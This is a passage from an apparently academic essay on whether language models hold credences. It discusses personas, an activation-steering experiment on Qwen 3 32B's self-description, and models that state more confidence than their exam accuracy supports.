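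Positing several believers can make each one stable by definition, as can the earlier suggestion that every conversation produces a separate agent. To support this view, we would need to tell the believers apart by something other than their disagreements, and each would have to give several answers that agree.

Personas meet the first requirement better, because researchers can identify them without asking about rivers. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and altered the stored activations along a direction associated with its usual assistant persona. When they asked it ten times who it was, it always called itself a "language model", whereas without the change it always called itself a "ghost in the machine".

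They also argue that personas correspond to a limited number of stable regions in a model's activations, which would limit the number of believers. The evidence for such regions is still partial. Not every role would count as a believer, since experiments they cite found that playing a historical figure leaves a model's representations of truth largely intact. The broad "evil" persona that training on narrow harmful tasks can produce changes those representations more widely.

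Personas are nevertheless an unlikely explanation of the river clusters, because changing "How likely is it?" to "What is the probability?" would probably not change the model's persona. Researchers could check whether the activations move towards another persona when the wording changes.

### No credence at all

If a model has no credence about the rivers, its readings may depend on the wording, on chance or on a tendency to state high confidence, but they won't track anything about the proposition. Those readings could still form a hump, clusters or even a very narrow spread. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, the main models answered only 16 to 29% of a set of ten-option exam questions correctly, but all of them stated much higher confidence. They still did so when asked for a percentage in a differently structured prompt, and for four of the five models the overstatement changed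 by less than 0.10.

Even so, these results don't show that the models had no credences. The overconfidence was worst when the token probabilities were spread over several options, so those probabilities showed signs of uncertainty that the stated numbers didn't. To conclude that a model has no credence, we would need similar failures across reports, token probabilities, bets and internal readings. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no internal representation that meets their four standards, and think that describing them as having beliefs would then probably not be very useful.

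Keeling and Street point out in their earlier paper that models might have credences that no current technique tracks. This is a good reason not to infer too much from a few failed measurements. But the more kinds of output we test without finding a common value, the less of the model's output a hidden credence could explain.

We can also limit the conclusion to the subjects where the spread is wide. A model may have no credence about the lengths of two rivers and still have one about the capital of France.
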